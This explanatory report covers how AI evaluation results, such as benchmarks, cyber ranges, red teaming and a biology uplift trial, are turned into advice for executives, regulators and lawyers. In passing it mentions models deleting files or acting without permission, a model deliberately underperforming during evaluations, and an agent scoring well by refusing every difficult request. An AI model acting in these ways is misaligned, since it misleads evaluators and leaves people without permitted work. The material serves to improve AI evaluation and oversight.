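# Turning AI evaluation results into legal and policy advice

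## Who needs advice from AI evaluations, and for which decisions

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model or system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are measures that limit misuse or unwanted behaviour, such as refusals, filters and restricted access. Developers evaluate their models before release, and government institutes and independent groups run their own tests. Executives, regulators and lawyers then make decisions that depend partly on the results, often without the training to interpret them. Translation means turning a test result into advice they can act on.

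### Kinds of evaluation

Researchers typically test a model by giving it a series of questions or scenarios and analysing its responses (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*). In his talk *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, Kevin Wei (2025), speaking as a fellow of the think tank RAND, ranked the main kinds of test by how closely they match what somebody would do with the model in the real world. More realistic tests take more money, time and expertise.

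The simplest evaluation is the multiple-choice benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. Wei compared the questions to those on the SAT, the American college entrance test. Software marks the answers, so an evaluator can test many models cheaply. In the next simplest kind of evaluation, the model writes its own answer, which then has to be judged. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses language models to mark these answers with schemes that subject experts wrote, and calibrates the marks against those of human experts. But AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* advises against making strong claims from automated tests alone, because such tests do not reflect how people use a model.

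In long tasks, the evaluator sets a complex goal, and the model works through the steps by itself or with some help. AISI makes heavy use of "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must find a hidden "flag" in a target computer system. Finding the flag proves success, so software can score the attempt. A cyber range is larger and simulates a whole network. In December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest range. The range took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Most of the expense of such a test seems to come from building it.

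Trials with people are at the top. An uplift trial gives two groups the same task, one with AI help and one without, and usually assigns people to the groups at random. Officials concerned about misuse want to know how much a model adds to what someone could already do with an internet search, and uplift trials come closest to measuring this. The trials are slow, and the organisers have to find harmless tasks that still resemble the harmful ones. AISI considers it impractical to run them in every domain of concern.

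In expert red teaming, specialists probe a model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards. It is not a separate rung on Wei's ladder. AISI uses it to test in depth, but it covers fewer areas than automated testing, and the testers usually try each scenario only once. Some evaluators also review a company's safety procedures.

Nobody has the resources to run the most intensive tests on everything, so AISI starts with automated tests and moves to more intensive ones if the results are worrying or surprising. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting, whereas full red teaming and uplift trials can take several weeks. AISI acknowledges that how well the automated tests predict the results of the more intensive ones is an open question. If an automated test misses a dangerous ability, AISI may never run the trial that would have found it.

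### Capability, behaviour and elicitation

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when the evaluator makes it try, while a behaviour evaluation (many researchers say "propensity evaluation") measures what it tends to do in a given situation. A model may be able to forge an invoice but never do so unprompted, while a much weaker model may delete files that nobody told it to touch. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) notes that some failures come from a tendency that distorts the model's decisions rather than from a lack of ability, and that the field has mostly measured capability. For example, *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a developer's risk assessment, compares a model's capabilities with those of human experts and rival models but contains only one propensity test, on honesty. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) offers researchers more propensity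 tests and points out that the EU's code of practice for AI developers suggests considering propensities.

One benchmark can produce findings about both capability and behaviour, which an adviser would use differently. Scale AI built DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses, in partnership with the US government's evaluation centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the roughly 30 models that Scale tested were generally about 50% accurate, a finding about capability. The models mostly answered questions even when they recognised them as potentially dual-use, a finding about behaviour.

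Capability results depend on elicitation, the effort evaluators make to draw out a model's full ability. AISI's methods include rewording prompts, adjusting the model's settings, training it further on the subject, breaking its safeguards, and scaffolding (wrapping the model in software that gives it tools and lets it try repeatedly). A model that fails after a weak effort may succeed for a criminal who tries harder. AISI wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get as much from a model as a motivated user would. Elicitation can also inflate a score if evaluators tune their prompts on the tasks they later count, so AISI keeps separate tasks for tuning and scoring.

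AISI described its Zero Energy findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". That description is fair for elicitation but fits the models' starting position less well, because a set-up error gave them more access to internal systems than the researchers intended, as Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

Evaluators also have to choose whether to test a model with its safeguards on. AISI asks developers for both the version the public will get and a "helpful-only" version. Tests with safeguards on show what an ordinary user could obtain, while tests with them off show the model's underlying ability, which matters if somebody steals the model or finds a way past its refusals. AISI ran Zero Energy with the models' cyber safeguards off and warned that the results do not reflect performance in public deployment.

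### Who produces results and who translates them

Developers test their own models and usually publish some results in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model. NPR found that details of how they reached those results can be scant.

AISI, a directorate of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology founded in 2023, tests some models before their release. Its American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, reported in November 2026 that CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, that it has no permanent leader and that it has stopped publishing its research. For now, American advisers therefore have less public government evidence to work from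 than British ones. Two former government officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration could alter or mute findings, while others expect the closeness to bring the centre prominence and perhaps money.

The independent groups, or third-party evaluators, include METR, which measures how well models work autonomously, Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour, and SecureBio, which tests knowledge of biology. They depend on developers for access to models. METR has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies, though it takes no other payment from them. NPR reported that SecureBio had agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model and received four. Under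 a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit the shorter time and disclosed this publicly. Such disclosures help readers judge how far to trust an evaluation that found no problems.

Governance researchers, think tanks, law firms and the policy staff of companies and agencies translate evaluation results into advice. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) compares this task with risk communication, the older practice of turning ambiguous evidence into usable guidance. RAND both runs evaluations and translates them. Wei advised evaluators to pick capabilities that officials already care about and can act on, even if these are not the most worrying ones in isolation, and to expect perhaps a minute of an official's attention. This is sensible if the aim is to be heard, but it means that the evidence officials see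 partly reflects the powers governments have.

Turning evaluation results into advice sometimes takes several stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 experts, brings research together for policymakers without making specific policy recommendations. The law firm Covington & Burling then condensed it for its own readers in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Advice can also go directly to a decision-maker, as when AISI's two directors, De Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

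### Three decisions

An executive at a developer must decide whether to release a model, release it with limits, or wait. If the model is very capable at hacking or biology, the company may make it refuse certain requests from the public. If it lies or exceeds its instructions, the company may disclose that or postpone the release. In practice, the company tests and fixes the model repeatedly before the decision. The executive needs to know whether the model, with the safeguards it will actually have, satisfies the company's safety framework, which is its published policy on which abilities require which precautions.

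A regulator may have to decide whether to open an inquiry into a developer. Suppose a published test suggests that a product does something its maker told customers it would not do. To open an inquiry, the regulator needs a specific suspicion that justifies the staff time and the demand for documents. It does not need proof, which the inquiry exists to collect. Legislators face a similar choice. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a tracker of American lawmakers' promises to investigate technology companies, including AI developers, after that month's elections.

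A lawyer advises a client on what it might have to pay or answer for if something goes wrong. Suppose a bank wants an AI agent to handle customers' accounts, but the developer's system card reports that the model sometimes acts without permission. If the bank goes ahead and a customer loses money, the customer's lawyers will probably cite the system card as evidence that the bank had been warned. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes that the provider supply evidence of the system's capabilities and known limitations, and that the organisation deploying it justify its use in that setting. Under this proposal, the bank would need to show why the model suits its own accounts and procedures, whatever the system card reports.

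### Five links from a result to advice

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how developers use capability evaluations. Developers work out how a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks for the harmful act, try to get the model to do them, and take some action if it succeeds. Advice follows a similar path in five steps: the result, a claim about the model, a claim about risk in the world, a comparison with a threshold or legal test, and a recommended action. AISI holds that it cannot turn results into assessments of risk without rigorous risk modelling, which explains how an ability would lead to harm. Wei made much the same complaint about evaluations that "just spit out a number".

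A hypothetical example shows the assumptions behind each link. An evaluator simulates the computer networks of fifty dental practices and instructs a model called Tern, with its safeguards off, to copy the patient records from each network.

Tern copied the records from 30 of the 50 networks. Counting these as 30 break-ins means assuming that the networks worked as intended. If the builders left a password where no real practice would leave one, some of the 30 are weak evidence that Tern can break into real networks.

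The claim about the model is that Tern can break into small office networks without human help. This assumes that the fifty networks resemble small office networks in general, and that customers will get the same version of Tern that was tested. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists the details that identify what an evaluator tested, including the model's version, settings, tools and computing budget. A claim that Tern can do no better than 60% would also assume that elicitation was adequate.

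The claim about risk is that Tern's release would lead to more thefts of patient records. An adviser who makes this claim assumes that thieves could get past the safeguards the evaluator switched off, that Tern would help them more than the tools they already have, and that nobody at the practice would notice in time. Zero Energy left a similar gap because its network had automated defences but no security team. So Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

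The adviser compares the result with the developer's framework, which in this example requires tighter access once a model gives "substantial help to unskilled attackers". The evaluator tested Tern alone, so the adviser has to assume that its solo success rate indicates how much it would help an unskilled attacker, and that 60% counts as substantial. AISI did not measure help to human attackers in Zero Energy either, but its findings still support OpenAI's judgement that both models meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*. A regulator might compare the same 30 out of 50 with the developer's promises to customers, and a lawyer would compare it with what a careful company should have foreseen.

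The recommended action is to offer Tern only to vetted security firms for six months. This assumes that vetting keeps thieves out, that dental practices use the time to repair their systems, and that no competitor releases an equally capable model in the meantime. The results from the fifty networks provide no evidence for or against these assumptions.

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers list and justify such assumptions for review by outside experts, and to halt development if the justification is inadequate. They think many of these assumptions cannot currently be justified, especially for models that might cause harm on their own initiative. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* proposes a more flexible standard, in which the evidence required depends on how severe an error would be, whether it could be reversed and what the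 alternatives are. Applied to Tern, the strict rule could stop the project altogether, while the flexible one might allow six months of restricted access, which the developer can extend or end.

The choice of action can also make weak links matter less. After Zero Energy, Haigh urged organisations to repair vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, disconnect services that do not need internet access and keep tested backups, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He acknowledged that none of this advice was new. Following it costs money, but it also protects against human attackers, so it would still be good advice if the models turned out to be much less dangerous outside the simulation.

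## What a test score does and does not support

In the Tern example, an evaluator counted 30 break-ins among 50 simulated networks, and an adviser concluded that Tern can break into small office networks. Psychologists and exam boards make similar inferences when they judge a person's ability from a mark. They ask how valid the inference is, meaning how well evidence and theory support a given interpretation of the score. In 1955 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". The same score can therefore support one claim well and another poorly. NIST, the American standards agency, complains that many AI evaluations do not state precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement is valid.

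### Three steps from a score to a claim

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) adapted these ideas to AI in *Measurement to Meaning*. Four of them then wrote *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a short guide for policymakers that reduces the method to three steps.

The reader first decides whether the claim is about a criterion or a construct. An evaluator can measure a criterion directly, such as accuracy at arithmetic, but can only infer a construct, which is an abstract quality such as intelligence. The reader then writes out the claim in full, for example "this model can be used as a calculator" or "this model is intelligent", and checks whether the evidence supports that exact claim. High marks in a school maths test are reasonable evidence that a model can do arithmetic but poor evidence that it is intelligent.

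The further a claim goes beyond the test, the more evidence it needs. Suppose a system accurately solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Salaudeen and colleagues think it is reasonable to infer that the system can also solve linear algebra problems from a textbook. The claim that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert would need much more evidence, because human reasoning also involves common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking.

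An evaluator can sometimes use a test score without settling which construct the test measures. If olympiad scores reliably predicted scores on the textbook problems, a university could use them to make that prediction without agreeing on whether they measure "mathematical reasoning" or "pattern recognition". This works when somebody has collected the outcomes and checked the predictions against them. For rare and serious harms there are few outcomes to check, so evaluators usually have to base their argument on a construct such as "cyber capability".

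### Five types of validity

The guide gives policymakers five questions to ask about the evidence, each for a different type of validity. In the hypothetical examples below, a bank tests an AI agent on 200 sample customer requests before letting it handle accounts.

| Type of validity | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover all the relevant cases? | The 200 requests include transfers and lost cards but no disputed payments. |
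| Criterion | Do the scores agree with an accepted standard, or predict a later outcome? | Agents with higher scores should make fewer of the errors that the bank's auditors later find. |
| Construct | Does the test measure the quality it is meant to measure? | The bank wants to measure care, but an agent can score well by refusing every difficult request. |
| External | Do the results hold in other settings? | The sample customers write clearly, whereas real ones misspell names and change their minds. |
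| Consequential | What happens when people use the score? | The bank buys whichever agent scores highest, so sellers train their agents for the test. |

The most important type of validity depends on the claim. If the bank only wants to know how well the agent handles requests like those it tested, it can concentrate on content and external validity. If it wants to call the agent "trustworthy", it also has to defend the test as a measure of trustworthiness.

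AI evaluators have begun to adopt this vocabulary. Government bodies from ten jurisdictions published *Best Practice* (2026), guidance for independent evaluators, through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The guidance asks evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, state what they have left out and justify their choice of tasks. It also warns that marking answers by machine can lead evaluators to test what a machine can mark rather than what they wanted to know. But it excludes the interpretation of results, so readers still have to judge for themselves how large a claim a score can support.

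### Three claims from one science test

The Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A benchmark (GPQA) has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with PhDs answer only about 65% of them correctly. Some developers have presented high scores as evidence of graduate-level reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues graded the evidence for three increasingly broad claims that people have drawn from such scores, though they describe the grades as subjective.

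The narrowest claim is that a model with a high GPQA score can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics, and chemistry. The score mostly supports this claim because the test is close to the task described. Experts wrote the questions, and the format resembles that of academic exams.

In their longer paper, Salaudeen and colleagues had reservations even here. The question writers may have left out relevant topics, and whether GPQA scores generalise is unverified without a comparison with other multiple-choice science tests. The policymakers' guide, itself a translation of research for officials, omits the second reservation and credits GPQA with "demonstrating generalization" to other graduate-level assessments. A policymaker who reads only the guide will therefore think the evidence is stronger than the underlying analysis supports.

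A GPQA score alone does not support the broader claim that the model can answer graduate-level questions across specialised scientific fields. GPQA contains no medicine or engineering, and its multiple-choice format may not test deeper analysis. To support the claim, an evaluator would need questions from more fields, including some that the model answers in its own words.

GPQA largely fails to support the broadest claim, that the model has general reasoning ability that carries over beyond any human specialism. To support it, an evaluator would have to show that the questions cover many kinds of reasoning, that the scores agree with those from established reasoning tests, and that high scorers also do well outside science, for example at logic puzzles or philosophical arguments. Scores could also be compared with results in real graduate exams.

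NIST later analysed the answers of 22 language models to GPQA-Diamond, a version of the benchmark, and estimated how difficult each question was for them. NIST's *New Report*, a summary from February 2026, states that these estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty labels the question writers had assigned. Models and people may find different questions hard, or the labels may be wrong even for people. Either way, an adviser cannot assume that a model that correctly answers the "expert" questions has done something an expert would find difficult.

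Salaudeen and his co-authors do not want policymakers to discard such benchmarks. They propose that before anyone deploys an AI system in a critical field such as healthcare, its developer should state which claims the evaluations are meant to support and why the evidence is valid for those claims. *AI validity frameworks*, an article by the law firm Reed Smith, suggests that organisations comparing AI tools consider such frameworks. A hospital that followed this advice would learn that a GPQA score concerns multiple-choice science questions, and would then ask for evidence about its own patients and records.

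### How much of a score is chance

Even the narrowest claim is subject to chance. Suppose a model succeeds in three of ten independent runs of a hacking test. The observed success rate is 30%, but a model with a much higher or lower true rate could get the same result. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates compatible with the data. Here, the exact 95% interval runs from about 7% to 65%, so the model might fail almost every time or succeed in most attempts.

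If the model fails all ten runs, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26%. A model with that rate would fail ten times in a row with probability 0.74¹⁰, or about 5%, so 26% is the one-sided 95% upper bound. In general, the bound for zero successes in *n* runs is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. Even a 1% success rate would be enough for a thief who can try a thousand times, and ruling out that rate at the same confidence level takes about 300 runs without a success.

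Larger samples narrow the confidence interval. Tern's 30 successes in 50 give an interval of about 45% to 74%, while a model that answers 80% of GPQA's 448 questions correctly has a margin of error of roughly four percentage points either way.

Many evaluators calculate their error bars with a textbook formula based on the central limit theorem, which describes how averages behave in large samples. For 3 successes in 10, the formula gives 2% to 58%. For 0 in 10, it gives 0% to 0%, which would mean that ten failures prove the model can never succeed. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points and finds other standard methods, including Bayesian ones, much more reliable. It also notes that the formula assumes independent samples, whereas evaluation questions often come in related groups. Ten questions about one laboratory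 procedure provide less information than ten questions about ten procedures.

Evaluators also have to decide what the percentage refers to. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST publication, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. If the evaluator ran Tern ten times against each of the fifty networks, the 500 runs would give a precise figure for those fifty networks but a less precise one for small office networks in general, because the sample would still contain only fifty networks. NIST points out that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. An executive who reads that one model "outperforms" another should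 ask which kind of accuracy the evaluator calculated.

Keller and colleagues also tried a type of regression that estimates the models' abilities and the difficulty of the questions together. It usually gives narrower intervals but requires more assumptions about the data. It can also distinguish between models that fail on particular questions and models that fail unpredictably. The models NIST tested averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about tables of data and on judging whether a logical argument was valid. On the table problems, they were more consistent when they answered the same question again, but their performance varied more between questions. A company could try to find the kinds of table that cause errors and avoid giving them to the model. On the logic problems, the model would more often answer a question correctly one day and get the same question wrong the next.

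These intervals account only for chance in the sample. They are calculated from the number of successes and the number of trials, regardless of whether the trials resembled the real world. If the fifty simulated practices had no staff watching for alarms, testing Tern on 5,000 similar networks would narrow its interval to within a point or two, but the result would still describe unwatched networks. Weak elicitation creates the same problem, since 300 failures with poor prompts put a tight limit only on the model's success rate with poor prompts. An adviser who reports "45% to 74%" should explain that the range does not account for the gap between simulation and real offices, and that no formula gives the size of that gap.

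American guidance on benchmark statistics is still voluntary. In January 2026, NIST announced draft practices for automated benchmarks in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running the test, and analyzing and reporting the results. According to the trade publication Executive Gov, it recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors.

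### When the questions are wrong

A test score can also fail to support a claim because the test contains mistakes. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems, with automated tests to check whether a model's repair works. Developers have used SWE-bench scores as a stand-in for the ability to do programming work independently, and Salaudeen and colleagues give an example from Anthropic.

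In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. Of these, at least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a programmer who solved every problem correctly could lose up to 16 percentage points. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, which would raise their scores.

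Because of these faults, the scores cannot support the claims that people most wanted to make. If one model scores 78% and another 84%, the second may be better at programming, or it may have memorized more of the published answers, including the particular solutions that the faulty tests accept. A confidence interval would not help, because repeating the test would not remove either fault. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Its audit probably understates the problem in one respect, because OpenAI picked problems that models failed and so was unlikely to find many tests that let wrong solutions pass.

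The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to read through the test items where they can, and to keep questions or answers private so that models cannot train on them. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST has started using private test data on a larger scale, under a programme announced in July 2026 that tests models on data their developers cannot see. But when questions are hidden, outsiders must trust whoever holds them to find the errors, whereas they could criticise SWE-bench because its problems were public.

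### Assumptions that evaluators would have to declare

Barnett and Thiergart propose requiring developers to list and justify their assumptions. They are mainly concerned with the claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, which is harder to support than the claim that it has one. When Tern copies the patient records, it shows that it can do so, at least in a simulation. But an evaluator can infer from a model's failure that it is safe only if several assumptions hold.

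Barnett and Thiergart identify three conditions that must hold before a test result can show that an existing model is safe. One is that the evaluators have thought of every route by which the model could cause harm. Suppose they find that a model cannot guess the passwords of a dental practice. The result is reassuring only if there is no other way in, and a thief might instead use the model to write a convincing email to the receptionist. Another condition is that the test is a good proxy, meaning that a model unable to do the test task could not do the dangerous one either.

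Finally, the evaluators must have drawn out enough of the model's ability, and how much is enough depends on the threat. Evaluators can give themselves an advantage over people who might misuse the model, for example by testing a version without safety training while the public gets only monitored access. To assess harm a model might cause on its own initiative, they need to get close to the true limit of its abilities, and the model might deliberately underperform. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify all three assumptions for misuse by people, but see no clear way to do so for autonomous harm.

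Barnett and Thiergart list seven more assumptions for forecasts about future models. Developers typically look for precursor abilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones, and plan to stop when they find them. This works only if a model needs the precursor first and the gap between the two is long enough for a scheduled test to fall within it. Barnett and Thiergart accept that a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write code with a well-hidden back door. But they know of no method for predicting whether there will be such a gap or how long it will be, and evaluators have no track record of accurate forecasts. Barnett and Thiergart consider one of the seven assumptions more manageable: evaluators may be able to keep track of the data, computing power and techniques that go into new models, especially if developers had to report them honestly.

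Barnett and Thiergart would still run evaluations when nobody can justify the assumptions, because the results are informative, but they object to using those results to argue that a model is safe. They propose a halt for high-risk systems unless reviewers judge that the assumptions hold "with very high probability", a standard that few policies of any kind would meet. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* accepts that an action can be justified even when the evidence has more than one explanation. On that view, a developer could restrict access to Tern before finding out whether it succeeded through skill or because the networks had unrealistic passwords.

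### What reporting standards require

Outsiders can check an assumption only if the evaluator wrote it down. In 2025 researchers proposed two standards for what evaluators should publish.

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities, drawing on consultations with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. A report should explain which threat the test concerns and what score would rule a dangerous ability in or out. It should give a sample question, the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were active, the elicitation methods, the number of runs and the statistical uncertainty. It should also compare the model with human experts or explain why it does not, and state what evidence would prove its conclusion wrong. If a detail is too dangerous to publish,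 the developer can show it to an independent body and publish that body's confirmation instead. The standard rates only the reporting, so a poor test can score well if it is clearly reported.

Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) cover the circumstances of an evaluation more fully in *Audit Cards*. They want reports to disclose who the evaluators were, how they were chosen and paid, what access and time they had, and who reviewed the work. They also want reports to state "obsolescence criteria", the changes to a model or its use after which readers should no longer rely on the findings.

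### How often published results meet the standards

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published before STREAM was. Taken together, the best reporting from all three met 16 of 23 criteria in part or in full. The best-documented single test met 11 of 20 applicable criteria in the o3 report, 11 of 23 in the Opus 4 report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report. None of the reports gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation or the conditions that would falsify its conclusions.

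Reed and his co-authors helped write the standard they applied, and some of the grading required judgement. They compared independent gradings for most tests and invited the companies to object. They also picked companies that disclosed more than most, so the industry average at the time was probably lower.

A missing detail, such as the format of a test, can change the meaning of a result. OpenAI's o3 report gave o3 and its predecessor o1 the same score, 59%, on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories. OpenAI had used a format in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which developed the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model must identify every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format had probably hidden the improvement, although the question set had also changed slightly.

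The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the others. That comparison is far more useful to an official worried about biological weapons, but it is imperfect because the experts took the virology test in a harder format than Gemini did.

Staufer and colleagues looked at 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, written by developers, government institutes and independent groups. They scored each one from 0 to 2 on nine kinds of information, and the average was 0.86. Most reports described what the evaluators tested and how. Only 12 of the 20 discussed their assumptions, 7 gave details of the evaluators' access or resources, and 3 disclosed anything about selection, contracts or conflicts of interest. None gave criteria for when its findings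 would become obsolete. Average scores ranged from 0.56 to 1.44 even among Google DeepMind's four documents.

The rules gave evaluators little reason to improve their reporting. Staufer and colleagues also read 21 laws, standards and company policies, and only two required or recommended that reports disclose the evaluators' access and resources. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a later review of 52 studies, found that researchers agreed reporting was still weak.

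Better forms will solve only part of this problem. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* warns that a completed checklist does not connect evidence to a decision. It calls for independent assessment when the consequences are severe, the assumptions are contested or the institution has an interest in the answer. A developer could meet every STREAM criterion for its virology tests, and the bank with the AI agent would still have no evidence about how the agent handles a disputed payment.

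## Trials that measure how much AI helps people do harm

Officials who worry about biological weapons want to know whether people who could not make them on their own could do so with AI. An uplift trial includes the person using the model, who may misunderstand its advice or lack the manual skill to follow it. A score on a virology test cannot settle the question because it measures only the model.

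The organisers recruit people who resemble the possible attackers, give them all internet access and randomly choose who also gets AI. Talented or diligent people are therefore equally likely to end up in either group, so a large difference in success rates is probably due to AI. Anthropic used an internet-only control group in its own trials because the internet is the most easily accessible alternative to a model. If 30% of AI users and 28% of the control group succeeded, most of the successful AI users could probably have succeeded with the internet alone.

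The organisers also name a primary endpoint in advance, the one outcome by which they will judge the trial. Researchers who measure twenty outcomes can expect about one to look statistically significant by chance even if AI has no effect, and they could present that one as their finding. Registering the endpoint publicly before the trial makes this much harder.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

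*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Most earlier ones had ten participants or fewer. The research non-profit Active Site ran the trial in Massachusetts from June to August 2025 with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. An independent statistician assigned 77 of them to the AI group and 76 to the internet group.

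Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five laboratory tasks. They worked alone and received goals but no instructions. Three of the tasks formed a "core sequence" that used low-risk materials to model the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The AI group could use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous questions. Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI before being assigned to a group.

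The primary endpoint was completing all three core tasks. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. Hong and colleagues changed their statistical test when few people succeeded, and lowered the pass mark for one task after the trial had ended. They made both changes before they learned who was in which group, so they could not have chosen the changes to favour a result. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but funders had no authority over the design.

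Four of the 77 people in the AI group completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The difference of −1.4 percentage points is not statistically significant. One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal, and two more would have made the AI group's rate higher.

The 95% confidence interval for the difference follows from the counts. Taken separately, the interval is 2.0% to 12.6% for the AI group and 2.8% to 14.5% for the internet group. The best case for AI is that its group's true rate is 7.4 points higher than observed and the other group's is 3.7 points lower. Both are unlikely to be true at once, so Newcombe's method, which Hong and colleagues used, combines the two distances like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

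upper limit = −1.4 + √(7.4² + 3.7²) ≈ +6.9 points

The same calculation in the other direction gives a lower limit of −9.9 points. The data are therefore compatible both with AI making novices much less likely to succeed and with AI doubling their success rate from 6.6% to 13.5%.

### No evidence of risk and evidence of no risk

A trial's finding of "no significant uplift" justifies the broader claim that "AI gives no uplift" only if the trial would probably have detected uplift that existed.

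The trial would have detected a very large effect. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% in the internet group and 40.4% in the AI group, a difference of 21.6 points. The upper end of the interval for the difference was 6.9 points, so the trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not help novices as much as planned for under these conditions. Active Site's plain-language account, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, similarly expresses "some confidence there was not a large effect".

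The trial could easily have missed smaller effects because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

Suppose that, before the trial, an adviser thought AI was equally likely to double the odds or make no difference. The chance of a non-significant result was about 64% if AI doubled the odds and at least 95% if it made no difference. By Bayes' rule, the result should lower the adviser's probability of a doubling from 50% to about 40%. In the actual counts, people with AI did slightly worse, which would lower it somewhat further. If the trial had had a 90% chance of detecting a doubling, the same non-significant result would have lowered the probability to about 10%. An adviser who hears that a test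 "found nothing" should therefore ask how likely it was to detect an effect if there was one.

### Where the figure of 1.4 comes from

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that people with AI are 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a "typical" task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) of 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). Both intervals include 1, the value that would mean AI had no effect.

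The raw counts for the core sequence give a ratio of 0.79, which favors the group without AI, while the model's estimate favors the AI group. The model uses information from the individual tasks, and the AI group did better on four of the five. This is a reasonable way to get more out of sparse data. The model gives an 86% probability that AI helps at least a little with a typical task. But the researchers chose this analysis after the trial (post hoc), so it is better suited to planning the next trial than to replacing the primary endpoint of this one.

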